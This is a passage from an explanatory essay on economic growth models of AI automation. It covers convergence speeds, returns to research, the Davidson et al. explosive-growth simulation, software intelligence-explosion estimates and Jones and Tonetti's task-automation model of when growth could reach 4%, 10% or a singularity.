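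growth rate of *g* = λ*n* × (1 − *g*/*g*\*)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that multiplies freely at first and then runs out of room. While *g* is far below its ceiling, the bracket is close to one and *g* rises by almost λ*n* of its own value each year. The rise then flattens out. For a hyperbola, the reciprocal 1/*g* falls by the same amount each year. Here the gap between 1/*g* and 1/*g*\* shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the wait until growth reaches *g*₁ is:

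years = ln[(1/*g*₀ − 1/*g*\*) / (1/*g*₁ − 1/*g*\*)] / (λ*n*)

In one example, research input grows at 1% a year, λ is one, growth starts at 2%, and the asymptotic rate is 20%. That asymptotic rate is in the range economists discuss; Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have a model of automation in which it is 19%.

| Growth rate | 1/*g* | Gap to 1/*g*\* | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
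| 2% | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 3% | 33.3 | 28.3 | 46 |
| 4% | 25 | 20 | 81 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 220 |
| 19% | 5.3 | 0.26 | 514 |

After ten years, growth on the logistic curve is 2.19%. On the hyperbola that starts at 2% with an exponent of 0.5, it is 2.22%, which is too close to tell the two apart. Yet the hyperbola passes 10% in year 80, 140 years before the logistic curve does.

Raising the asymptotic growth rate from 20% to 200% makes little difference, since growth still takes 70 years to reach 4%. The growth rate of research input matters far more. If it rises from 1% to 4% a year and the asymptotic rate stays at 20%, every wait in the table falls to a quarter of its length, and growth passes 4% after 20 years. Halving λ doubles the waits.

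Trammell and Korinek give a formula for the asymptotic growth rate of an economy in which machines do the research but people still have to make the goods, including the machines. Better technology makes workers more productive, so they can build more machine researchers. This partly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas and reduces the exponent β to β − λ. The asymptotic growth rate is λ × population growth / (β − λ). If λ is 1 and β is 1.05, returns to research *r* are 0.95, just short of the explosion condition, and population growth of 1% gives an asymptotic growth rate of 20%. The speed of convergence is still λ times population growth, or 1% a year, as it was before automation.

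At more usual values of *r*, the ceiling on growth is low. If *r* is one third, automating research alone raises the long-run growth rate from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it. With population growth of 1%, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

These waits assume that research input rises smoothly from its present level, but automation could make it jump. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the graphics processors that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Total computing capacity of this kind has doubled about every ten months for six years.

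If λ is one, a tenfold jump in research input would immediately multiply technology growth by ten. The path of growth after that depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. In the economy with an *r* of 0.95, growth would rise at once from 2% to its ceiling of 20% and stay there, rather than taking centuries to reach it. With *r* at one third, technology growth would go from 1.3% to 13%, halve within about four years and fall below 2% after 25. Technology would have almost tripled by then, so even this temporary burst would matter a great deal. Trammell and Korinek add that the burst might not be temporary, because faster research would bring forward the machines that can take over production as well.

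### Published speeds for research-based models

Research-based models that also include saving and investment generally converge slowly. In *Transitional Dynamics in R&D-based Models of Endogenous Growth*, Steger (2002) calibrated a general model of this kind and found a convergence speed of 0.5% a year for a market economy, compared with 0.7% if a planner ran the same economy in everyone's interest. The market economy converges more slowly because firms with monopoly power keep the return on saving too low, which weakens the incentive to accumulate capital.

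Changing the parameters one at a time made little difference, and population growth had the largest effect. The logistic result suggests why. If λ is 0.6, Steger's value for research labour, and research input grows at 1% a year, the speed of convergence is 0.6% a year. Steger (2003), *The Segerstrom Model*, analyses a model in which firms improve the quality of existing products and each improvement makes the next one harder. That model converges at 1.9% a year. The paper also reports the figures for Jones's 1995 model and for the standard model in which households choose their saving.

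| Model | Speed per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Capital only, households choose saving | about 12% | about 5.5 years |
| Solow, capital share of one third | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Solow, capital share of three quarters | 2% | 35 years |
| Research on product quality | 1.9% | about 38 years |
| Jones's 1995 research model | – | 62 years or more |
| General research model, planner | 0.7% | 102 years |
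| General research model, market | 0.5% | 137 years |

The figure for Jones's model comes from holding the saving rate and the division of labour fixed, so it leaves out some of the ways people would respond.

### Today's growth may already be a transition

If convergence takes a century, an economy may be far from its balanced path even when its growth looks steady. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argues that this was true of the United States, although most economists took its 125 years of growth in income per person, at about 1.8% a year, as a sign that it was on its balanced path. Schooling and the share of workers in research had also been rising, and neither can rise forever. Average schooling among adults went from about 8.5 years in 1950 to 12.5 in 1993. Over the same period, the share of workers in research more than quadrupled across the five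 large economies whose researchers produce all new ideas in the model.

Jones calls the result a *constant growth path*. Growth is constant, as on a balanced path, but the forces behind it are temporary. He divided the 2% annual growth in US output per hour between 1950 and 1993 among its sources.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Rising share of workers in research | 0.97 |
| Rising education | 0.63 |
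| Growing workforce, and so more researchers | 0.32 |
| More capital relative to output | 0.09 |
| Workers moving from production to research | −0.01 |

Only growth in the workforce can continue indefinitely, so the long-run rate in this calculation is about 0.3% a year. Jones's other method gives a rate between 0.06% and 0.4%. By either method, at least 80% of the growth was transitional.

King and Rebelo's objection doesn't apply here, because physical capital plays almost no part in this transition and interest rates need not have been high. The data on research are weaker. The official count covers only science and engineering at degree level, so it probably missed the early work of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. Research has also become more formal, which may exaggerate its measured growth. Jones found that if the research share had grown at half the measured rate, education and research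 would still account for 75% of growth.

This kind of transition can take a long time. Less than 1% of workers were in research in 1993. Even starting from 1% and growing at the measured rate of 3.6% a year, the share would take more than 120 years to reach 100%. If the share stopped rising and only the workforce grew, technology growth would slow gradually. With the values in the table, a workforce that grows at 1.2% a year and a λ of one, the logistic formula implies that technology growth would take about 33 years to halve.

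Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, expect such a slowdown at some point, though they think researchers in China, India and other emerging economies may postpone it by a few decades. They also mention artificial intelligence as a possible source of faster growth. A model that assumes growth naturally settles at 2% will therefore tend to overstate growth without AI. The realistic alternatives may be a slow decline towards a few tenths of a per cent and a rise towards a much higher rate.

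### When machines replace labour in production

Growth can accelerate much faster if machines can do all the work of making goods, including more machines. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, total output is the sum of what machines make and what people make:

output = *A* × capital + *B* × labour

They interpret *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If *A* is 1, and the machine sector reinvests 35% of its output and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year, the sector grows at 30% a year from the beginning. This growth requires no new ideas, because a second machine is as useful as the first.

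The only delay is the time a small sector takes to become a large part of the economy. Suppose machine production starts at 1% of output and grows at 30% a year, while everything else grows at 2%. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of output.

| Years from the start | Machines' share of output | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 7 | 7% | 4% |
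| 13 | 29% | 10% |
| 16 | 50% | 16% |
| 22 | 82% | 25% |

The machines' share also follows a logistic curve, but its rate is 28% a year, the difference between the two growth rates, compared with 1% in the research example. Starting from a smaller base, with machine production at 0.1% of output, delays every date by only about eight years. Slower reproduction causes a much longer delay. If the machine sector grows at 10% a year, total growth takes 44 years to reach 4%.

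So the main question is how quickly machines can reproduce, and they could be able to do every job yet still reproduce slowly. Capital today is worth roughly three years of output, so if fully automated capital were no more productive, *A* would be one third. Reinvesting 21% of output would then give growth of just 2% a year, and reinvesting all of it would give 28%. Trammell and Korinek allow for this when they write that growth will be rapid unless *A* is very low or people save almost nothing.

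Cost also determines when the process begins, because firms have no reason to build machines that can do all work until doing so is profitable. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages eventually make it profitable, however expensive the machines are at first. If owning and running such a machine costs ten times a worker's wage, and wages rise at 2% a year, the wait is 115 years. If the machine's cost also falls by 20% a year, the wait is about ten years.

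Scarce land can slow the process further, because a small land share raises the long-run growth rate but also slows convergence to it. Trammell and Korinek point out that their economy in which land earns 5% of income, with an asymptotic growth rate of about 27%, is a Solow model with land in place of labour. The Solow formula therefore gives a convergence speed of 5% × (27% + 5%), or about 1.6% a year, which implies a half-life of 44 years.

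Suppose capital is worth three years of output when automation becomes complete, and people keep investing 21% of output. Growth rises from 2% to 3.2% at once, passes 4% after nine years and 10% after 65, and takes more than 150 years to reach 20%. Trammell and Korinek call it a technicality that growth in this economy stops accelerating. That is fair as a remark about the long-run rate, but growth over the coming decades depends more on the starting point than on the land or the long-run rate. Capital would earn about 32% a year before depreciation, so its owners might invest much more. If they invested half of output, growth would jump to 12% immediately. Trammell and Korinek think saving could rise or fall as returns increase.

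Consumption can also grow more slowly than the number of machines. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still requires workers, and capital earns a fixed share of the income from making those goods. If that share is one third, 30% growth in machines gives 10% growth in consumption.

### Finding the speed that governs a model

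Which of these speeds applies to a model depends on what has to build up before growth can rise, and how fast it is building up now. In the Solow model, it is capital relative to output. In a model driven by ideas, it is research input, and in the fast case, it is the share of output that comes from self-reproducing machines. A model can contain all three, in which case the quickest to build up usually causes the first acceleration, and the slowest determines when growth settles at its asymptotic rate.

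The date at which growth reaches 4% or 10% depends on the early acceleration. A published half-life can be a poor guide to this, because it normally describes convergence close to the balanced path. In the logistic example, the gap to the ceiling eventually closes at 1% a year, which suggests a half-life of 69 years, but growth takes 240 years to cover the first half of the distance from 2% to 20%. Papageorgiou and Perez-Sebastian (2007) found in *Is the asymptotic speed of convergence a good proxy for the transitional growth path?* that comparing two research-based models only by their speed near the balanced path could mislead. They recommend studying the whole path from a starting point far from balance.

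Whether growth soon becomes fast often depends on the source of research input. With *r* at 0.32 and λ at one, human research input that grows at 4% a year keeps technology growth at 1.3% indefinitely. If machines take over the research and their number grows at 30% a year, as in the fast case, the ceiling on technology growth rises to 9.6%, the speed of the logistic curve rises to 30% a year, and technology growth passes 4% after about five years. This calculation assumes that the number of machines keeps growing at 30% a year. If better technology also lets machines reproduce faster, and no land or other fixed input limits their number, growth has no ceiling and the waiting-time formula for hyperbolas applies again.

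## Simulating a jump in automation from today's starting point

AI can speed up its own development in several ways. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, better chips let more of them run, and higher output pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues modeled these feedbacks together and simulated an economy in which AI suddenly takes over part of the work. If it takes over all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, output in the model becomes infinite in about six years. That date depends heavily on how fast software and chips are already improving when the simulation starts, and the explosion condition doesn't include those starting rates.

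### One condition for the whole economy

The model tracks AI software, the quality of computer hardware, general technology, output and capital. The supply of AI labour is software efficiency times hardware quality times the amount of hardware, so a better algorithm, a faster chip and an additional chip all work like extra AI workers. AI labour has four uses: producing output, software research, hardware research and research on everything else. In each use, AI does a fraction *f* (the automation share) of the tasks that workers used to do, and people do the rest.

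Davidson and colleagues combine the tasks with a Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard choice in economics. It sets the elasticity of substitution at one, so a task's share of total spending stays the same however cheap the task becomes. If AI does 10% of the tasks in a field of research, doubling AI labour multiplies research input by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%.

The explosion condition comes from counting how many further doublings of AI labour follow an initial doubling. That initial doubling raises input to software research by *f* doublings, so software improves by *r* × *f* doublings, where *r* is the returns to research in that field. Hardware quality improves in the same way.

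General research also raises technology by *r* × *f* doublings, which raises output. The higher output pays for more capital, which raises output again. Capital earns 40% of income, so each initial doubling of output leads to another 0.4 of a doubling, then 0.16, and so on. Including the first doubling, these add up to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the final gain in doublings is the initial gain divided by labour's 60% share.

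In production, 5% of workers' tasks amounts to 3% of all production, because workers earn only 60% of income. Doubling AI labour there raises output by 3% of a doubling, and the response of capital brings this up to 5%. Higher output buys more hardware in the same proportion, so every doubling of output is also a doubling of AI labour. Growth is hyperbolic if the whole round produces more than one new doubling:

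*f*(production) + *r* × *f*(software) + *r* × *f*(hardware) + *r* × *f*(general research) / labour share > 1

In money terms, a dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

Davidson and colleagues estimate *r* at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research.

| Work that AI does | Weight in the condition | Automation share needed if AI works only there |
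|---|---|---|
| Producing output | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.53 | impossible |

The weights add up to 7.53. If AI does the same fraction of tasks everywhere, the condition holds once that fraction exceeds 1/7.53, or 13%.

Hardware supplies two-thirds of that total, so the low threshold depends mainly on the value of 5, an estimate that each doubling of cumulative chip research has brought five doublings of quality. Those returns are unusually high. If future returns were only 1, the uniform threshold would rise to 28%. Davidson and colleagues say in their column that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much for explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. The weights above give a factor of five for that comparison, and ten is closer to the factor for hardware research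 compared with general research.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* is more cautious about hardware. It estimates the chance that each feedback loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Returns of 5 would be well above the threshold for chip technology, so the 65% estimate suggests serious doubt that the historical returns will last.

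### From a condition to a date

The condition contains only shares and ratios, not growth rates or years. If research, investment and invention all proceeded at a hundredth of the speed, the threshold would still be 13%, but every event would take a hundred times as long to arrive.

To get dates, Davidson and colleagues start the simulation from recent trends. Software efficiency grows at 110% a year, a tripling every year, which matches the column's statement that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Hardware quality grows at 37% a year, doubling in about two years. The automation shares then jump once and stay at their new values.

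| Tasks that AI does after the jump | Sum in the condition | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere | 0.75 | none |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| Everything | 7.53 | about 1 year |

(The paper is inconsistent about which scenario takes 9 years and which takes 16. The table follows its figure, in which more automation brings the earlier date.)

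A larger sum doesn't always bring an earlier singularity. With 20% automation everywhere, the sum is higher than with full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere, yet the singularity comes three years later. This is probably because the 20% scenario relies more on hardware, which responds more slowly to extra research. Hardware supplies two-thirds of the feedback in that scenario, but only a fifth in the software scenario. In the research equation, when research input starts to grow faster, a field's growth rate adjusts at a speed of roughly β times its current growth rate. If λ is one in both fields, β is 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, which gives adjustment speeds of 110% and 7% a year. Software therefore responds within months, while hardware takes a decade or more.

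### Very fast growth without a singularity

The economy with 10% automation is below the threshold, so it has no singularity. But its output eventually doubles every year, far above the 30% a year that counts as transformative growth.

Feedback can greatly increase growth before growth becomes explosive. At 10% automation, each doubling of AI labour produces another 0.75 of a doubling, then 0.57, then 0.43, and the series adds up to about four doublings, including the first. People still do 90% of the tasks, so long-run growth is about 3.7 times what it would be without automation. The same calculation gives 1.4 times at 4% automation and 9 times at 12%. Growth doubles at about 7% automation by this method, close to the 8% that Davidson and colleagues report.

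But multiplying growth by 3.7 isn't enough to make output double every year. If population and research input grew at 1% a year, output would grow at 1.5% without automation and 5.6% with it. The simulation reaches a much higher rate because it also assumes that research inputs grow very fast. If these inputs would have kept software growing at 110% a year and hardware at 37% even without automation, then with 10% automation, AI labour ends up growing at about 540% a year and output at about 84%, which doubles output every ten months.

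That assumption is hard to sustain. With *r* at 1, software can keep growing at 110% a year without AI's help only if its research inputs also triple every year. Inputs at the leading companies have recently grown about that fast (the earlier estimate for OpenAI was 115% a year), but ten years of tripling would multiply them by 59,000. Growth may never reach a long-run rate that depends on this, even if the model is right about everything else.

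### What makes the six-year scenario fast

In the six-year scenario, AI does all the software research, so software progress doesn't depend on ever more people. But with *r* at exactly 1, software keeps growing at 110% and accelerates only with more computing power.

A simplified version of the scenario shows how much of the speed comes from that source. Let hardware quality keep improving at 37% a year, with no feedback from AI to hardware, and set λ to one. The growth rate of software then grows exponentially, multiplying by 1.37 each year. This is the double-exponential case from the beginning, which has no singularity. AI does 5% of workers' tasks in production, or 3% of all production, so output growth gains 3% of the growth rate of AI labour. Everything else contributes the usual 2%.

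| Years after the jump | Software growth per year | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 230% | 10% |
| 4 | 480% | 18% |
| 5.7 | 900% | 30% |

In this version, which isn't hyperbolic, output growth reaches 30% at almost the same time as the full model reaches its singularity. The full model's extra feedbacks bring these dates forward somewhat. So if an economy starts with software growing at 110% a year, whether growth is hyperbolic has little effect on when it becomes transformative.

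Growth passes 4% on the first day of the simulation because of the assumed jump in automation. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, an economy with 5% automation in production pays 3% of its income to AI labour. The supply of AI labour more than quadruples every year, which immediately adds over four percentage points to growth. The simulation can't predict when growth will pass 4% in the real economy, because that depends on when AI takes over the tasks.

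The later rows depend on a very large extrapolation. By the time output growth reaches 30%, software is more than a billion times as efficient as at the start. Tripling every year for ten years would improve it only 59,000-fold. Nobody knows whether algorithms have that much room for improvement. If software could improve only a millionfold, growth in the table would peak at about 22% after nearly five years and then fall. With a thousandfold limit, growth would peak at about 14% after a little over three years.

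The full simulation also requires a great deal of capital. If capital stays worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, an economy growing at 10% a year has to invest 45% of its output. At 30% growth it would have to invest 105%, which is impossible without borrowing from outside the economy. Davidson and colleagues call the investment rates in the simulation unrealistic. The simplified table avoids this problem because it assumes no investment beyond what the usual 2% growth requires.

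In another respect, the starting point may be too slow. The 37% covers only improvements in hardware quality, but companies are also buying far more hardware. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a growth rate of 119% a year. If that continued for even a few years after the jump, software would accelerate much faster than in the table. It can't continue for long, though, because spending on chips would eventually outgrow the economy.

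The six-year date also leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, although Davidson and colleagues think these bottlenecks matter. They describe the calibration as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope exercise.

The simulation cuts growth off at 200% a year, but this choice matters less. An economy growing that fast on a hyperbola is one year from its singularity date if the exponent is 0.5 and five years away if it is 0.1, so the cut-off makes a noticeable difference only when the feedback is weak.

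If software, hardware and research inputs all started at half the assumed growth rates, and the rest of the economy slowed in proportion, every date would be twice as far away. The six-year scenario would take 12 years and the 16-year one would take 32. At a fifth of the assumed rates, they would take 30 and 80 years. Even then, software would initially be growing at 22% a year, eleven times as fast as output in the frontier economies.

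All these waits are counted from the jump in automation. GovAI mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If at that point AI took over all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, the simulated singularity would come in 2034. But completing such projects is not the same as doing all software research, and the scenario also requires automation in factories, offices and chip laboratories. On the other hand, automation would probably keep spreading after the jump, but the simulation holds it fixed.

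### Estimates of returns to software research

The value of *r* for software matters most if AI automates software research well before other work. Hardware and output then contribute little, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Davidson and colleagues' value of about 1 is at the threshold, so small errors in the estimate change the conclusion.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula that shows how sensitive the result is to *r*. A 1% rise in cumulative research changes the growth rate of technology by *r* − 1 per cent. Doubling cumulative research therefore raises the growth rate by 87% if *r* is 1.9, but by only 5% if *r* is 1.07. The last column of the next table applies the waiting-time formula to software that initially grows at 110% a year, with λ = 1 and no new hardware.

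| Source of the estimate | *r* | Change in growth rate when research doubles | Time until the singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.825 | −11% | never |
| Davidson and colleagues | about 1 | about 0% | never at exactly 1 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | +5% | 14 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, lowest central estimate | 1.2 | +15% | 5.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, highest central estimate | 1.9 | +87% | 1.9 years |

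The chess estimate comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring how research effort turns into progress. The paper uses Stockfish, a leading chess program, because the data on it are the best available. Estimates for other kinds of software are much less precise. The 90% intervals for *r* are 0.82 to 2.42 in computer vision and 0.46 to 3.67 in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. The interval is 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under constraints, and 1.28 to 6.90 for SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Of these four intervals, only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

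Even the chess result shows only a positive correlation between research and progress. The link was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), but progress may also attract researchers, and *Estimating Idea Production* could not separate the two effects. It also found that the common shortcut of dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of research effort probably gives a substantial overestimate for chess. If the shortcut has the same bias in AI research, estimates that rely on it are too high.

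The figures 1.2 and 1.9 are GovAI's summary of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize. They think experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is the return to efficiency, or how much more research a given amount of computing power can do. Its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A software explosion occurs in 49% of random draws from the plausible values of every input. That percentage also depends on whether AI learns to perform new research tasks fast enough, but efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of draws.

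Most of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about how fast software efficiency is improving, which someone could in principle measure. Published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24%.

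Whether growth is hyperbolic depends less on the value of *r* for software when AI also does some of the work in the rest of the economy. If AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks, growth is hyperbolic for any software *r* above 0.67, which includes the chess estimate. The value of *r* still affects how quickly growth accelerates. In the simplified version of the six-year scenario, the growth rate of software initially rises by 37% of its own value each year. It would rise by only 14% with *r* at 0.825, and by 89% with *r* at 1.9.

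### How fast software could accelerate alone

GovAI calculates that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottlenecks appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. On a hyperbola, growth becomes ten times as fast when 90% of the time to the singularity has passed, so the singularity would come about two months later.

This is quicker than the waits in the table of estimates, where the tenfold speed-up comes after 1.7 years with *r* at 1.9 and almost five years with *r* at 1.2. GovAI must therefore have assumed a faster start or a λ above one. Both are possible, but a faster start is easier to defend. GovAI estimates that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ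 thousands. If this larger workforce tripled the pace of software progress at the moment of full automation, every wait in the table would shrink to a third of its length, or less than two years with *r* at 1.2 and about seven months with *r* at 1.9.

Much of the earlier work, like GovAI's calculation, starts from full automation. Tadepalli points out that a 2025 model of a software explosion does so too. It was built by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, two of the economists behind the whole-economy simulation. The waits in such models don't include the time needed to reach full automation. GovAI judges that the productivity gains from AI are still too small to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

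Adding researchers may also not help much if they must share the same computers for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this objection with a formula in which research labour and computing power are hard to substitute for each other. With one plausible setting of the formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying that there is no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

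A ceiling like that would rule out a singularity from software alone, but progress could still be very fast. Software efficiency now triples in about a year, and at 30 times that pace it would triple every 12 days.

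## Adding tasks that still need people

Even if software efficiency tripled every 12 days, an economy would still need more than software. A bakery with perfect software still has to knead dough, heat ovens and deliver bread. How much explosive growth in one sector raises total output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Davidson and colleagues set σ to one in their simulation, which means that unlimited productivity in any group of tasks makes total output unlimited. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and output stays finite as long as any task depends on people.

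Economists call essential tasks that improve slowly *weak links*. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the example of a car. Some of its parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but the others limit how fast it can go.

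### What unlimited productivity is worth

The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5, because output then behaves like the average speed of a journey. If one stage takes 2% of the travel time, even infinite speed on that stage saves only that 2%, so the average speed rises by a factor of 1/0.98, which is an increase of about 2%. A task's share of total income corresponds to the stage's share of travel time.

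Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the gain for any σ below one:

output after / output before = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of income that the affected tasks earn before they become infinitely productive. The table shows the level that output reaches, as a multiple of its old level.

| Share of income affected | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
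|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would add about 2% to output at a σ of 0.5, and less than 1% at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. In their larger example, AI does all cognitive work, which they assume earns half of labour's two-thirds share of income. At a σ of 0.3, unlimited productivity in that third of the economy adds 19% to output (they print 18%, but their formula gives 19%). If the gain arrived evenly over ten years, it would lift growth from 2% to 3.7% a year, just short of the 4% mark. Conversable Economist reports that a summer 2026 journal article by Charles Jones also finds a 19% gain, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

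These gains are small partly because the formula holds the inputs to all other tasks fixed, so the people whose cognitive work AI takes over do nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks, and were as good at them as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double. The gain at a σ of 0.3 would then be 48% instead of 19%. If investment also restored the old ratio of capital to output, output would reach 2.7 times its original level, which over 20 years means growth of about 7% a year. It is generous to assume that every office worker could become an electrician or a nurse, but the 19% gain is for an economy that hasn't adjusted at all.

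The evidence for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is indirect. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which give values of 0.3 (the mean in a review of many estimates), 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits because firms can replace labour by giving machines additional tasks, which makes the measured elasticity higher than σ.

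They also point to the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If other tasks were easy to replace with computing, that share should have grown. The decline is good evidence that σ is below one, but it fits a σ of 0.7 as well as 0.3, and the table shows how much the value of σ matters.

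### Where past growth came from

The formula describes a single jump, so it doesn't give dates. To work those out, we need to know how fast machines take over tasks and how fast the machines improve. Jones and Tonetti estimated both rates for the United States since 1950.

In their accounting, either a machine or a person can do a task, and firms switch to the machine when it becomes cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would:

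productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers improvement in people and everything else that raises productivity in all tasks. Total factor productivity, the output that measured capital and labour don't explain, grew by 1.2% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. Estimates put the baseline's contribution at −0.1 percentage points a year and capital's average share at 35%. Machines improved an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and 9.5 points faster in the computer industry. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost, even if machines had improved just as much.

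To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". By these estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. A forecast that uses these numbers depends heavily on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace was half that, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

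### How automation feeds on itself

Jones and Tonetti then let automation, ideas and capital drive one another. A fixed share of output funds research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines become cheaper than people for more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research and capital. The model has no separate AI sector, and research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy.

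In the calibration, σ is 0.3, the returns to research *r* are one third, population grows by 1% a year and investment is 20% of output. People get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure the two economists chose by introspection. Machines improve at the pace of private business as a whole or, in a second version, at the pace of the computer industry.

The strength of the loop, Φ, is the number of further doublings of output that result from each doubling. Each doubling of output eventually produces a third of a doubling of ideas. On past patterns, a full doubling of ideas raises output by about 2.9 doublings once capital has adjusted, which makes Φ 0.95. If every machine improves like computers, Φ is 2.06. Growth becomes explosive if Φ is above one, provided that the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

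What happens in the end depends on the hardest tasks, about which the historical data are silent, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

| The hardest tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth on past patterns | Growth if machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do them all at some finite date | rises to 100% | singularity | singularity |
| People always do 3% of tasks | falls to zero | falls towards 0.5% | falls towards 0.5% |
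| The human share shrinks towards zero but never gets there | settles near 36% | approaches 19% | singularity |

The 19% comes from the formula Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ), whose result is very sensitive to Φ when Φ is close to one. It would be 9% at a Φ of 0.90 and 49% at 0.98. Jones and Tonetti's shortcut for calculating Φ from historical data gives 0.98 instead of 0.95. With their other values unchanged, Φ would exceed one if capital's long-run share of income were above 38% instead of 36%, and the share in 2023 was 42%. Φ is therefore too close to one to tell whether growth on past patterns is hyperbolic.

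### The simulated dates

Adding tasks that still need people makes little difference to growth this century. If past patterns continue, growth in income per person rises from 2.0% in 2020 to only 2.5% in 2075. Income is then about 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. (The draft dates the 13% to 2060, but its growth rates fit 2075.) The three endings are indistinguishable for 75 years, and growth is unlikely to reach 4% before the next century in any of them. Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI*, puts infinite income about two centuries away even if machines eventually do everything.

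The acceleration is slow because, at the start, ideas get harder to find almost as fast as research spending grows. Total output, and with it research spending, grows by 3% a year, including population growth. The stock of ideas grows by 1% a year, and each 1% makes new ideas 3% harder to find, so the growth rate of ideas hardly changes. Part of the early acceleration comes from outside the loop. Jones and Tonetti's accounting includes an unexplained drag of 0.6 percentage points a year on productivity, which they allow to fade to zero. That alone could lift growth from 2.0% to 2.5%.

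If every machine improves like computers, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These results come from a March 2026 draft, which includes a warning that its numbers may change. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from May, gives 13.0% instead of 9.6% for 2040, and 2.6% instead of 2.5% for 2075.

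The fast simulation also begins in 2020, with growth jumping immediately from 2% to more than 4%. That jump did not happen, so it is better to count the simulation's timeline from whenever machines throughout the economy start to improve as fast as computers. In the simulation, growth reaches 10% about 20 years after that point, and the singularity comes after nearly 40 years.

### Why the simple formula gives 23 years

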